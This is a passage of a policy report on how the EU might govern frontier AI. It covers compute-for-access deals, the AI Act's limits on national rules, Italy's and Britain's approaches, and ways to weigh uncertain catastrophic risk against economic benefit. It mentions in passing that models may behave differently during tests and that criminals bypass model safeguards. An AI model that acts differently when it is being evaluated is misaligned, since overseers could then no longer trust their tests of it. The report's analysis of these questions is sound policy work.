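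Nič summarises its central proposal, "compute for access". American and Chinese developers urgently need places to build data centres. A European country would offer a site, a grid connection and quick permits. In return, the developer would sign a contract guaranteeing access to its models, including restricted programmes such as Project Glasswing, on the same terms that customers in its home country get. A developer that broke the contract could lose its favourable electricity supply and, in the extreme case, its chips.

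The plan calls for EUR 100 billion to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing power from 5% to 15% by 2030. Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026) puts the private investment the plan is meant to attract at EUR 1.5 trillion. Krone's *Experten-Papier* quotes Schnitzer as saying that the 45 gigawatts of extra power needed for data centres require about EUR 1.3 trillion.

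A contract would help most if developers favoured domestic customers for commercial reasons. It would help less against an order like the one in June, because an American company would break the contract rather than disobey its own government. With billions of euros at stake in Europe, the company would have a strong reason to lobby against the order, but the US government could still refuse. Data centres also take years to build. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* concludes that Europe has limited leverage in the AI supply chain.

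Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*, suggests increasing that leverage through a coalition. Chipmakers depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, South Korea makes advanced memory chips, and Japan makes other chip equipment. Each country is easy to pressure alone, but together they could bargain for access. This answers part of RAND's objection, provided that South Korea and Japan would risk a quarrel with the United States for Europe's sake.

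Guaranteed access can complement safety duties, because a government that hosts the data centre and has a contract with the developer can ask for test results and early warnings as well as access. Making Europe the world leader in testing and safety technology is also one of the strategy's goals. But bargaining could weaken the duties, since a developer whose data centre a government badly wants may ask for gentler supervision in return. The EU could prevent this by keeping Article 55 out of such negotiations, which should be feasible because the Commission enforces it, while national governments grant the permits.

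### Building European capacity

Europe could depend less on foreign decisions if it had its own frontier model. According to Nič, the strategy estimates that a serious attempt would cost about EUR 800 billion in its first three years and calls a half-hearted one probably the worst option. The Commission speaks of "hundreds of billions" but is trying to build capacity in steps.

The European Frontier AI Initiative began in November 2025. Through it, the Commission, France and Germany want to fund risky research, attract talent and help start new companies. In a related competition, the EUROPA consortium won time on Europe's public supercomputers to develop an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. The Centre for Future Generations recommends CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, as an example for mixed international teams, but notes the difficulties over intellectual property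 and sensitive research. These projects would give Europe experienced engineers and useful models, but probably not a substitute for Mythos within a year or two.

The AI Office also convened an Expert Forum of more than 100 developers, investors, researchers and officials, which first met in April. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the forum's July report, which is not the Commission's official position. The experts consider weaker models an imperfect substitute for frontier ones, so they recommend building capacity and securing access at the same time. They give priority to computing power and energy. Industrial electricity in the EU cost more than twice as much as in the United States in 2025. The experts also count Europe's "regulatory strength" among its bargaining assets.

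According to Agenda Digitale, the forum defines sovereignty as the ability to access models developed anywhere, choose between suppliers, control how the models operate in Europe and keep some of the economic value. Independent audits are part of that control, so safety duties serve sovereignty under this definition. The experts' request for more legal certainty about training data could conflict with the Act's copyright duties, but it is unlikely to conflict with the Act's rules on dangerous capabilities.

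The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, COM(2026) 502, would give frontier projects part of the Union's computing power, in addition to what member states provide. The proposal offers resources to European developers but does not oblige American companies to sell to Europe. A model built with these resources would have to meet Article 55 of the AI Act, like any other model, once it entered the stricter tier, and the EU could make thorough safety tests a condition of the computing time.

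Shortages of money and officials' attention are a bigger obstacle than legal incompatibility. The EU's special envoy for industrial AI told the Commission on 30 November that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, and asked for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). The AI Office has to help European developers reach the frontier and also supervise those that do. If its help succeeds, it may find it awkward to restrict a model that European taxpayers have paid for.

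## Leaving the choice to national governments

The EU could let each of its 27 member states decide how much risk from frontier AI to accept, instead of adding duties for the whole Union. The EU treaties generally favour national decisions, but the AI Act has already moved most of this one to the EU level. A national government would have few legal ways to regulate frontier models more strictly than its neighbours.

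### When the Union may act

Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (consolidated text, European Union, 2020) sets out three principles. Under conferral, the Union has only the powers that the member states gave it in the treaties. Under subsidiarity, where the Union shares a power with the states, it acts only if the states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the Union can do better because of the action's scale or effects. Under proportionality, the Union does no more than the aim requires. For example, if yearly audits controlled a risk well enough, a duty to get approval before each release would be disproportionate, even though the Union had the power to act.

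The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* explains that subsidiarity is meant to protect the member states' ability to decide for themselves. National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a Commission proposal on this ground. The Commission must reconsider the proposal if the objections reach a third of the parliaments' votes, which has rarely happened.

The EU has no general power over AI safety. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU replace differing national rules with common ones for the sake of the internal market. Such rules must have a real link to that market. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive banning most tobacco advertising, partly because banning advertisements on café ashtrays and parasols did not help trade between member states. A further rule for models that companies use only internally could face a similar objection,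 because those models are not traded. Legislators could answer that the models influence the products companies sell, or that member states would otherwise pass conflicting laws.

### What a member state may still decide

Maximum harmonisation stops member states from adding stricter rules of their own, as they may under the many EU environmental laws that set only a minimum. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that states must also stop applying conflicting national rules and accept products that comply with EU law. Recital 1 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) describes the Act as a law of this kind, which prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised".

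*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, an article in the Common Market Law Review, argues that the Act leaves national governments almost no room to regulate AI systems, although it places substantive obligations on only a small part of those systems. A national law requiring a licence for AI systems that recommend holidays might therefore be illegal, even though the Act imposes almost no duties on them.

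Recital 1 of the AI Act mentions systems rather than models, and a recital cannot forbid anything by itself. For models on the market, the obstacle to national rules is Chapter V, which sets common conditions for selling them throughout the Union. If France required Mistral to obtain a permit before each release, a court would very probably set the French law aside.

It is less clear whether states can regulate models that never reach the market. If Huijts is right that the Act generally leaves out internal research models, a state could argue that it may still set containment rules for laboratories on its territory. A developer could reply that legislators deliberately left research before release free of such rules.

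Member states cannot supervise general-purpose models either, since the rule in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reserves this power for the Commission. The official reason, given in the European Commission's *Recital 162*, is to make the best use of expertise gathered at Union level. A national authority that distrusts a model can ask the Commission to act. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), if the request concerns an AI system that the AI Office alone supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot, the office should say within four months whether it will act and give reasons if it will not.

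Article 114 contains two exceptions, but they are of little use for frontier AI. Paragraph 4 lets a state keep an existing national rule on grounds such as public security, health or the environment, but no member state appears to have had a law on frontier models before the Act. Paragraph 5 lets a state introduce a new rule if it has new scientific evidence relating to the environment or the working environment, and if the problem is specific to that state and arose after the EU adopted its law. A model's hacking ability doesn't meet these conditions, because it threatens every country and has little to do with the environment or the workplace.

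The Commission has six months to approve or reject a national rule under either exception. If it does not decide in time, the rule counts as approved. Upper Austria tried to use paragraph 5 in 2003 to ban genetically modified crops. The Commission refused because it found no new evidence and no problem specific to the region, and the Court upheld the refusal in 2007.

States have more freedom over how people use models and what happens when they cause harm.

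| Area | What a state may do | Where its freedom ends |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Choose, test or refuse models for its army and intelligence services | The Act still covers systems that also serve civilian purposes |
| Public purchasing | Demand an outside test report before a ministry buys | Conditions must relate to the contract and treat EU suppliers equally |
| Work | Give employees stronger rights when employers use AI | The rules bind employers rather than model developers |
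| Criminal law | Punish people who use AI for fraud, hacking or abuse | A crime of releasing a model that complies with the Act would probably conflict with it |
| Liability | Make it easier for companies to claim damages | The Product Liability Directive allows little variation in the claims it covers |

The national security exemption covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Verfassungsblog notes that member states have long tried to keep the Union out of national security, and that the Court has responded by setting many conditions. In 2020, for example, it held that governments could not escape EU privacy law just by invoking national security when they ordered telecoms companies to store customers' data. A government therefore could not ban a commercial model from offices and shops just by calling it a security threat.

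The Act expressly allows national laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to employees than its own rules (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). German works councils, for example, have been able to bring in an expert more easily since 2021 when an employer introduces AI. States may also keep general laws that limit AI even though they weren't written for it. A law that only doctors may sign prescriptions, for instance, restricts what a medical chatbot can do, whoever developed it.

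Liability law probably gives national governments their strongest influence over frontier developers. The revised Product Liability Directive doesn't cover claims by companies, so national law still governs them. EU rules normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. Portugal could therefore require courts to presume that a developer in California was at fault when a clinic in Porto sues it over a hack. The clinic would still have to enforce any judgment it won, which is easier if the developer has assets in Europe.

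### Italy's law

Italy was the first member state to pass its own comprehensive AI law alongside the AI Act. Law 132/2025 has 28 articles and has applied since 10 October 2025. It adds no obligations to those in the AI Act, as Technology's Legal Edge's *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. The Commission gave an opinion on the draft, according to A&O Shearman's *Law No. 132 of September 23, 2025*.

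The law instead sets rules in areas left to member states. *Italian Law No. 132/2025 as the First National Implementation Act* (Bokszczanin-Gołaś, 2026) describes new rules for healthcare, employment and the courts. Employers must tell their staff when they use AI in work processes, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Italy enacts Law No. 132/2025 on artificial intelligence* (2025). BioDiritto's *Italy Law No. 1146 2025* explains that the law makes it a crime to distribute deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) that cause unjust harm to the person they depict. The law also confirms copyright for works made with the help of AI if they result from the author's own intellectual effort.

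None of these rules would make a frontier developer test its next model more carefully. The closest is a public purchasing provision that steers Italian authorities towards suppliers that process strategic data in Italy and towards models with high standards of security and transparency in training. A developer that ignores this preference may lose a public contract but can still sell to other customers.

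### The case for national choice

European countries already accept different levels of risk from other technologies. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban growing a genetically modified crop even if the EU has approved it as safe, and 17 soon did so. A similar arrangement for AI would let a cautious country ban a model that its neighbours allow, without either side having to persuade the other.

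Mistakes also do less damage when only one country makes them. When the Italian data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in 2023, the other member states kept it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy and other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Other governments could learn from the block what harm such a decision does. But Italians made more use of tools to bypass blocks, so a national ban on an online service can be hard to enforce.

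Governments can learn from each other's rules in the same way, but for rare disasters this takes a very long time. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious accident is 5% in a country with light rules and 2.5% in one with strict rules. The chance that neither country has an accident in ten years is

0.95^10 × 0.975^10 ≈ 0.46

The strict rules halve the danger, yet in almost half of such comparisons there would be no accident from which to learn.

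### When effects cross borders

The economist Wallace Oates formalised the argument about differing preferences in 1972. His decentralisation theorem concerns public services that affect only the people in the area providing them and that a central government could not provide more cheaply. For such services, letting each area choose its own level is at least as good as imposing one level on everyone, and better where people in different areas want different levels.

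In a simple example with two countries, each unit of safety effort is worth EUR 2 billion to the citizens of country A and EUR 6 billion to those of country B, who worry more. An effort of s units costs a country EUR s²/2 billion. If each country chooses for itself, A makes an effort of 2 and B an effort of 6, and their combined gain is EUR 20 billion. The best common rule requires an effort of 4 from both. That is too much for A and too little for B, so the combined gain falls to EUR 16 billion.

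Now suppose that part of each country's effort protects people in the other country. Each government counts only the protection its own citizens receive, so it makes less effort.

| Share of protection that goes abroad | Combined gain with national choice | Combined gain with a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | EUR 20 billion | EUR 16 billion |
| 20% | EUR 16.6 billion | EUR 16 billion |
| 25% | EUR 15.8 billion | EUR 16 billion |
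| 50% | EUR 11 billion | EUR 16 billion |

With these numbers, the common rule becomes better than national choice once about 24% of the protection goes abroad. This threshold would be lower if the two countries' preferences were closer together.

When a country sets a safety rule for frontier models, a large share of the benefit probably goes abroad. Criminals who bypass the safeguards of a model trained in Paris can attack a hospital in Porto as easily as one in Lyon. Most of the benefit of a French safety rule for that model is therefore an externality that goes to people outside France.

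The costs may be much more concentrated than the benefits. Suppose a rule for a European developer is worth EUR 4 billion to the whole Union but costs the developer's home state EUR 1 billion in lost jobs and tax revenue. If the home state receives 15% of the benefit, it gets EUR 0.6 billion, for a net loss of EUR 0.4 billion. It will refuse the rule, although the Union would gain a net EUR 3 billion. The state would need at least 25% of the benefit to accept. France has about 15% of the Union's population and Germany about 19%, so neither would reach that share if the benefit were spread in proportion to population.

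The other states could compensate the home state, because they would gain EUR 3.4 billion from the rule and the home state needs only EUR 0.4 billion to break even. But each would prefer the others to pay. A qualified majority in the Council can avoid this problem by outvoting the home state, but it might also pass a rule that costs more than it is worth. If the same rule were worth only EUR 0.9 billion, the other states would still gain about EUR 0.77 billion and might vote for it, leaving the Union EUR 0.1 billion worse off. Supporters of national choice can fairly ask for an estimate of costs and benefits before a majority imposes a rule on the one or two countries that have a frontier developer.

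Enforcement of EU data protection law can depend heavily on where a company has its main European office. Under the GDPR, the authority in that country leads most cases against the company. For many American technology companies, this is the Irish authority. In December 2020 it proposed to fine WhatsApp at most EUR 50 million. Other national authorities objected, and after a binding decision by their joint board the fine rose to EUR 225 million in 2021. The Irish authority may simply have interpreted the law differently, but the case suggests that other countries should be wary of relying entirely on a developer's home regulator.

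Most frontier developers have no home state in the EU. A member state can influence these developers only through access to its market, and a small market gives it little influence. Suppose a developer makes a yearly profit of EUR 2 billion in the EU. If its sales are proportional to the size of each national economy, about EUR 32 million of that profit comes from Portugal. A Portuguese safety requirement that cost EUR 40 million a year would drive the developer out of Portugal, but the same requirement for the whole EU would take only 2% of its EU profit.

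### Many rulebooks and few experts

Differing national rules would also divide the single market. According to Recital 3 of the AI Act, they could reduce legal certainty for companies and hinder the circulation of AI across borders. If one country required a test at 10^25 operations and another at 10^26, and each required its own report, the developer would pay several times to produce much the same information. Countries could agree to accept each other's tests, but developers would then have reason to get tested in the least demanding country.

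There are also too few experts to staff 27 separate supervisors. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* observes that many member states have been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the AI Act. Those authorities' work mostly concerns AI systems such as recruitment software, which are much easier to assess than a frontier model. The AI Office's safety unit already looks small with about 40 people, and dividing them evenly among 27 national supervisors would give each one or two.

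These objections are strong enough to show that EU duties on how developers build, test and secure frontier models would meet the subsidiarity test. A member state can't protect itself well by regulating alone, and the EU can regulate once for all member states.

### Where effects stay local

The case for national choice is much stronger when the choice is about how people use a model. If a country brings chatbots into its schools, the effects fall mainly on its own pupils. Estonia launched a national programme in September 2025 to bring AI tools into upper secondary schools. Another country might prefer to keep them out, and after a few years both could compare exam results, costs and teachers' views. This comparison would be useful because it would cover thousands of pupils and wouldn't depend on a rare accident.

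The same applies to tax offices, courts and public hospitals. Voters in one country may want a human official to make every decision about benefits, even if this means longer waits, while voters in another may accept more automation in return for faster answers. Both governments can buy the same model, which has already met the Union's safety requirements, and use it differently.

Governments can use public purchasing to ask for more than the law requires. Public bodies in the EU spend about 14% of GDP on goods and services. AI is a small part of this, but developers value large public customers. A health ministry could require a recent outside test of a model's resistance to hacking before buying it. Other customers might benefit from any resulting improvements, because the developer trains the model once for everyone. But a ministry cannot make a developer accept the contract, so purchasing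 works best when several countries set the same conditions.

Some public uses of AI also affect neighbouring countries. The power failure of April 2025, which had nothing to do with AI, hit both Spain and Portugal because their grids are connected. If Spain let an AI agent control its grid, Portugal would have good reason to want a say in the safeguards.

### The British approach

The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020 and can choose its own policy on frontier AI. So far it has funded expertise rather than imposed duties on developers. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

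The UK government continued its policy in November's budget. According to the Society for Computers and Law, the budget included £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The money is part of a package of more than £600 million, which also provides £165 million for protection against biological threats, including a new laboratory, and £60 million for AI-based cyber defences. The government calls this a "distinctively British approach to AI".

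The institute shows that one country can build enough expertise for leading developers to want it to test their models. Its research also helps those who do not fund it, including the European Commission, which used its findings in the July action plan on cybersecurity. But the institute depends on developers' goodwill. It had not received Mythos 5.1 by September, and it cannot order a company to repair or withdraw a dangerous model.

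EU countries can copy the useful part of this approach without changing the AI Act, since the Act does not prevent a national institute from testing a model with the developer's consent. France created such a body, INESIA, in January 2025 by bringing together existing public organisations. If a national institute finds a serious danger, it can pass the evidence to the AI Office, which has the legal power to act.

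## How to weigh severe but uncertain harm against economic benefit

When the Union or a national government decides on a safety rule, it has to compare a cost that people pay every year with a disaster that may never happen. Authorities commonly use one of three decision rules. Under cost-benefit analysis, they express gains and losses in money and approve a measure if the gains are larger. The precautionary principle lets them act against a serious possible harm before the science is settled. Tolerability rules set a level of risk that nobody may exceed, and below that level they require companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

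An invented case shows how they differ. Suppose a new duty for frontier developers costs Europeans EUR 2 billion a year, mostly through delays and lost sales, and so far more than an audit duty would. It halves the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost EUR 5 trillion, more than a quarter of what the EU produces in a year. If the chance without the rule is p, the expected yearly saving is

S = 0.5 × p × EUR 5 trillion

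At a chance of 0.1%, the rule saves EUR 2.5 billion a year and is worth its cost. At 0.05% it saves EUR 1.25 billion and is not. The break-even chance is

p = 2 / (0.5 × 5,000) = 0.08%

with both amounts in billions. The verdict therefore changes somewhere between one disaster in 1,000 years and one in 2,000.

### A chance that nobody can measure

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of houses. There has been no AI disaster of this size, and a few years without one provide very little evidence about whether the yearly chance is above or below 0.08%. Being 95% confident from experience alone that it is below 0.08% would take about 3,740 years without a disaster, since 0.9992^3,740 ≈ 0.05, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

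Experts can offer judgements instead, but these differ widely. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills the human race by the end of the decade above 10%. A 10% chance spread evenly over four years is about 2.6% a year, which is more than thirty times the break-even chance, and for a much worse outcome. Yann LeCun regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering errors. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in July that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement is a reason for concern, but it doesn't give an analyst a probability to put into the formula.

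The claim that the rule halves the danger is just as shaky. If most of the danger came from models the EU cannot regulate, and the rule removed only a tenth of the total danger, the break-even chance would rise to 0.4%.

### What cost-benefit analysis does with the doubt

The usual method is to average the estimates, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. Suppose an analyst gives the pessimists' estimate of a 1% yearly chance a weight of 10%, and an estimate of 0.01% a weight of 90%. The average is 0.109%, so the rule saves about EUR 2.7 billion and passes. Almost all of that saving comes from the pessimists' estimate, so the result depends on how much the analyst trusts that group of experts. If the analyst halves their weight to 5%, the average falls to about 0.06% and the rule fails.

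It would be more honest to publish the break-even chance of 0.08% and let legislators judge whether a higher chance is plausible. They would then not be arguing over a total that looks like a measurement. The US Department of Homeland Security has taken this approach to rules against terrorism, where it faces the same lack of data.

Averages also don't show who gains and who loses. If legislators reject the rule, developers and their customers keep EUR 2 billion a year, while the risk falls largely on people who had no say. Risking a stranger's life for a fortune is morally different from risking one's own, even if the sums are the same. Cost-benefit analysis usually tests only whether the winners *could* compensate the losers. Analysts can list the effects for each group separately, but the method does not determine how much inequality to accept for a larger net benefit.

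The method's treatment of irreversible loss is harder to correct. A 0.1% chance of losing EUR 5 trillion has the same expected value as a certain loss of EUR 5 billion a year, but the Union could easily absorb the smaller loss and might never recover from the larger one. Economists can give extra weight to large losses by assuming that each euro matters more to people as they become poorer. With a mild version of this assumption (logarithmic utility), the break-even chance falls from 0.08% to about 0.07%. With a stronger version (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 3), it falls to just below 0.05%, and the rule passes in both of the original cases. The correction is reasonable, but somebody has to choose how strong to make it. At any strength, it fails for extinction, because it values a loss by how much it matters to the people who survive it.

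### Precaution in EU law

Article 191 TFEU bases the Union's environmental policy on the precautionary principle but does not define it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives it a much wider scope, including human, animal and plant health. The principle applies when scientists have identified a possible danger but cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) similarly describes it as a basis for action when uncertainty rules out a full cost-benefit analysis.

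Under the Communication, authorities must start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. Any measure must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, treat comparable situations alike, be consistent with earlier measures and take account of the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. Authorities must review it as new evidence arrives, and they must not aim for zero risk. They can also decide to fund research, warn the public or do nothing. Equal treatment matters for frontier AI because nearly all the developers are foreign, and a rule that spared European ones would look like protectionism.

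The EU courts tested these ideas in a dispute over animal feed. In December 1998 the Council banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers had used for about 30 years to make pigs and poultry grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance on to people, so related medicines would stop working. Nobody had proved that this happened. Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle* that the Commission's scientific committee found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned the product. A later Danish study on live rats did not change the committee's view. Pfizer, the world's only producer, asked the courts to annul the ban.

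Pfizer lost case T-13/99, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council of the European Union* (2002), in the Court of First Instance, the lower court within the Court of Justice of the European Union. The judgment requires a scientific risk assessment, as thorough as the circumstances allow, before any preventive measure. The authority does not have to prove that the danger is real, but it may not act on "mere conjecture". After the assessment, it may wait for more research or act on what it knows. Segnana notes that the court regarded resistance to antibiotics as practically irreversible, and that an authority which rejects its experts' opinion must give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. Legislators have wide discretion because judges intervene only against manifest errors and abuses.

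A parallel judgment on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, may be even more useful for regulating AI. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the institutions could ban this product without a separate scientific opinion because they already knew enough about other antibiotics of the same class. By analogy, legislators could set a rule for all models with strong hacking skills without first assessing each one.

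For the invented rule, legislators would begin with a scientific assessment. Hacking tests and incidents such as July's break-in at Hugging Face would probably show that the danger is more than conjecture, but a thought experiment alone might not. Legislators would not need to show that the chance exceeds 0.08%, but they would need to look for cheaper measures. Suppose a lighter rule costs EUR 300 million a year and cuts the chance by a third. Even if the chance is only 0.05%, that rule prevents about EUR 830 million in expected damage. The stricter rule costs another EUR 1.7 billion and removes only a further sixth of the original danger, so the extra cost is justified only if the chance is above about 0.2%. Legislators could still choose the stricter rule if they considered the remaining danger unacceptable, but they would have to explain why.

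Paskalev (2012) points out in *Taking Reasoning Seriously* that the precautionary principle allows authorities to act but does not oblige them to. Two governments could therefore apply it correctly to the same evidence and reach opposite decisions. According to the foreword to a 2005 book by the American scholars Marchant and Mossman, such varied use hampers regulation and trade.

Paskalev also sees a difficulty in requiring science to establish some degree of probability before politicians may take precautions, because often it cannot. Cautious scientists also tend to leave mere possibilities out of their conclusions. In his example, the advisers who first assessed BSE, or mad cow disease, in Britain stressed that little was known and more research was needed, but officials took this to mean that the risk was low. A report that finds "no evidence" of loss of control over AI could mislead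 officials in the same way if hardly anyone has been able to test for it.

*Fact or Fiction* discusses a 2019 judgment on pesticides in which the Court of Justice held that precaution requires legislation to give authorities enough information to assess a risk. That is a good argument for independently verifying what AI developers declare, though it supports prior approval less clearly. Approval rules make producers show that their products are safe, as for medicines and pesticides, but EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that authorities may shift the burden of proof to producers only case by case, not for products in general.

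### As far as is reasonably practicable

The third rule comes largely from a 1949 British mining case, in which the Court of Appeal in London held that a mine owner must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Britain's Health and Safety Executive later added two limits. It regards a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, companies have to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. The Commission argued that the words "reasonably practicable" in British law weakened EU law on safety at work, but the Court of Justice rejected its complaint in 2007.

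Suppose that "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the expected benefit. The invented rule then passes as long as

3 × 0.5 × p × 5,000 ≥ 2

and the break-even chance falls from 0.08% to about 0.027%. At 0.05%, where ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects the rule, developers would have to accept it.

The upper limit can have more drastic consequences. The Health and Safety Executive considers an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its yearly chance at a site exceeds 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%. If legislators used that figure for the much larger disaster in the example, halving the chance from 0.1% to 0.05% would not be enough, nor would halving it again to 0.025%. Developers would have to find further safeguards or stop, whatever the cost. A limit for one chemical plant may not suit a whole industry with much larger benefits, but legislators who rejected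 it for that reason would have to choose another figure and defend it.

| | Chance of 0.1% | Chance of 0.05% | No credible figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost-benefit analysis** | Adopt the rule | Reject it | Depends on the estimate the analyst assumes |
| **Precautionary principle** | Authorities may adopt it | Authorities may adopt it | Authorities may adopt it if the danger is more than conjecture and the rule is proportionate |
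| **Tolerability, without an upper limit** | Adopt the rule | Adopt the rule | Require recognised good practice |
| **Tolerability, upper limit of 0.02%** | Adopt it and do more, or stop | Adopt it and do more, or stop | Nobody can say whether the limit is met |

When engineers can't calculate a risk, they fall back on good practice, meaning what a careful company in the same position would do. This is the most practical feature of the third rule, because an inspector who doesn't know the chance of a disaster can still check whether a laboratory isolates its test networks. Relying on good practice works well for containment and protection against theft, where other industries have long experience. For models that may behave differently during tests, nobody yet knows what good practice is.

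### When caution costs lives

The American law professor Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, argues that a strict version of it contradicts itself. A ban creates risks as well as removing them, so the principle would forbid the ban too. AI already helps doctors detect breast cancer earlier and researchers develop vaccines faster, according to dpa-AFX.

The result of the invented case changes a good deal if the rule delays such benefits. Suppose each year's new medical tools save 3,000 lives in their first year, and the rule delays them by two months. That delay leads to 500 more deaths a year. If analysts value each life at EUR 4 million, the rule's total cost doubles to EUR 4 billion and the break-even chance rises to 0.16%, so the rule's costs exceed its expected benefits even at a 0.1% chance.

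This is a serious objection to a ban, but a weaker objection to precaution as the EU defines it, since the Communication requires authorities to consider the consequences of both acting and not acting. They may still get the balance wrong, because a minister can expect blame for a disaster that a rule might have prevented, but hardly anyone will blame her for patients who died because a tool arrived two months late. Legislators could reduce the problem by exempting narrow medical tools, though a tool built on a delayed frontier model would still arrive late.

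Ignoring probabilities altogether does not help. The maximin principle is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and Sunstein himself has some sympathy for it where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its chance. But it gives an absurd answer in the invented case. The disaster can happen with or without the rule, and the worst outcome is EUR 2 billion worse with it, so a regulator following maximin would reject the rule and favour only a measure that made the disaster impossible.

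Industry has proposed an "innovation principle" to balance precaution. In 2013 the heads of a dozen large companies, including Bayer and BASF, asked the EU to take full account of the effect on innovation whenever it considers precautionary legislation. National ministers endorsed the idea in the Council in 2016. Critics reply that no EU treaty contains such a principle. Campaigners such as Corporate Europe Observatory add that the lobby group behind it, the European Risk Forum, included chemical and tobacco companies that stood to gain from weaker rules.

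The innovation principle's origin doesn't make it wrong, but the principle doesn't help estimate how likely the disaster is. If it only means that legislators should count lost inventions, it is sensible but adds little to a proper cost-benefit analysis. For instance, lost innovation worth another EUR 1 billion a year would raise the break-even chance in the original case to 0.12%. If it means that doubts should count in favour of new technology, it reverses the precautionary principle, which ministers can't do for environmental policy without changing the treaty.

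### Waiting for better evidence

Legislators do not have to make a final decision now. If research will soon show how dangerous frontier models are, waiting may be better, especially if a mistaken rule would be hard to undo. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value".

Suppose the yearly chance of disaster is equally likely to be 0.2% or 0.01%, and a year of research will reveal which. The rule brings a net gain of EUR 3 billion a year if the chance is 0.2%, and a net loss of EUR 1.75 billion a year if it is 0.01%.

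| Policy | Expected net gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule permanently | EUR 6.25 billion |
| Wait a year, then decide | EUR 13.5 billion |
| Adopt now, repeal if the danger proves small | EUR 14.1 billion |

Waiting is much better than a permanent rule, but a temporary rule is slightly better than waiting because it also protects people during the year of research. This is the economic case for the review called for in the Communication. If the estimates were slightly less alarming, the temporary rule would cost more than it saved in the first year, and waiting would be better.

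The table assumes that legislators can act at once, but the EU rarely can. If passing or repealing the rule took an extra year, the figures would fall to EUR 12 billion for waiting and EUR 13.25 billion for adopting now. A clause that ends the rule automatically unless legislators renew it would avoid the delay in repealing it.

Waiting is also useful only if someone uses the time to learn. Under the Communication, how long a precautionary measure lasts depends on scientific progress rather than a fixed date, and research should continue in the meantime. Developers hold much of the relevant evidence, so a legislature that postpones a strict rule but requires outside testing will know more in a year than one that only postpones the rule.

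Once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall all the copies. Holding the model back for three months costs some sales, but the developer can still choose whether to publish it. A burdensome rule can also do lasting damage, for instance if a European developer gives up and its engineers move abroad. The value of keeping options open therefore favours whichever step is easier to reverse, which will sometimes be the release.

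### The joint statement of November 2026

Two groups that advise the European Commission used reversibility as a test in a joint statement published on 16 November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The groups were the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors. On its news page, the Commission calls a joint statement by the two an unusual step, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026).

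The advisers argue that traditional safeguards are no longer enough. They want the EU to enforce the AI Act without weakening existing rules, and to update regulation as the technology develops, but they do not ask for a particular new law. They also recommend more European capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it, and a system for learning from incidents and near misses. They would let lower-risk applications move faster, but require stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

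Autonomy and reversibility are useful criteria because officials can judge them without knowing the chance of a disaster. A translation tool whose user reads every sentence has little autonomy, and its errors are easy to correct. An agent that can change a power grid's settings on its own is highly autonomous, and publishing a powerful model's parameters is almost impossible to undo. An authority with 40 safety experts could sensibly use these criteria to decide what to examine first.

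They are less helpful when the same model serves both kinds of use. A frontier model may power both the translation tool and the grid agent. A rule about deployments can treat the two differently, but a decision about whether to release the model affects both. The statement also calls safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for AI development and deployment, but recommends a "proportionate" approach. Taken literally, an absolute requirement leaves no room for weighing costs, and if it means zero risk, no frontier model could meet it.

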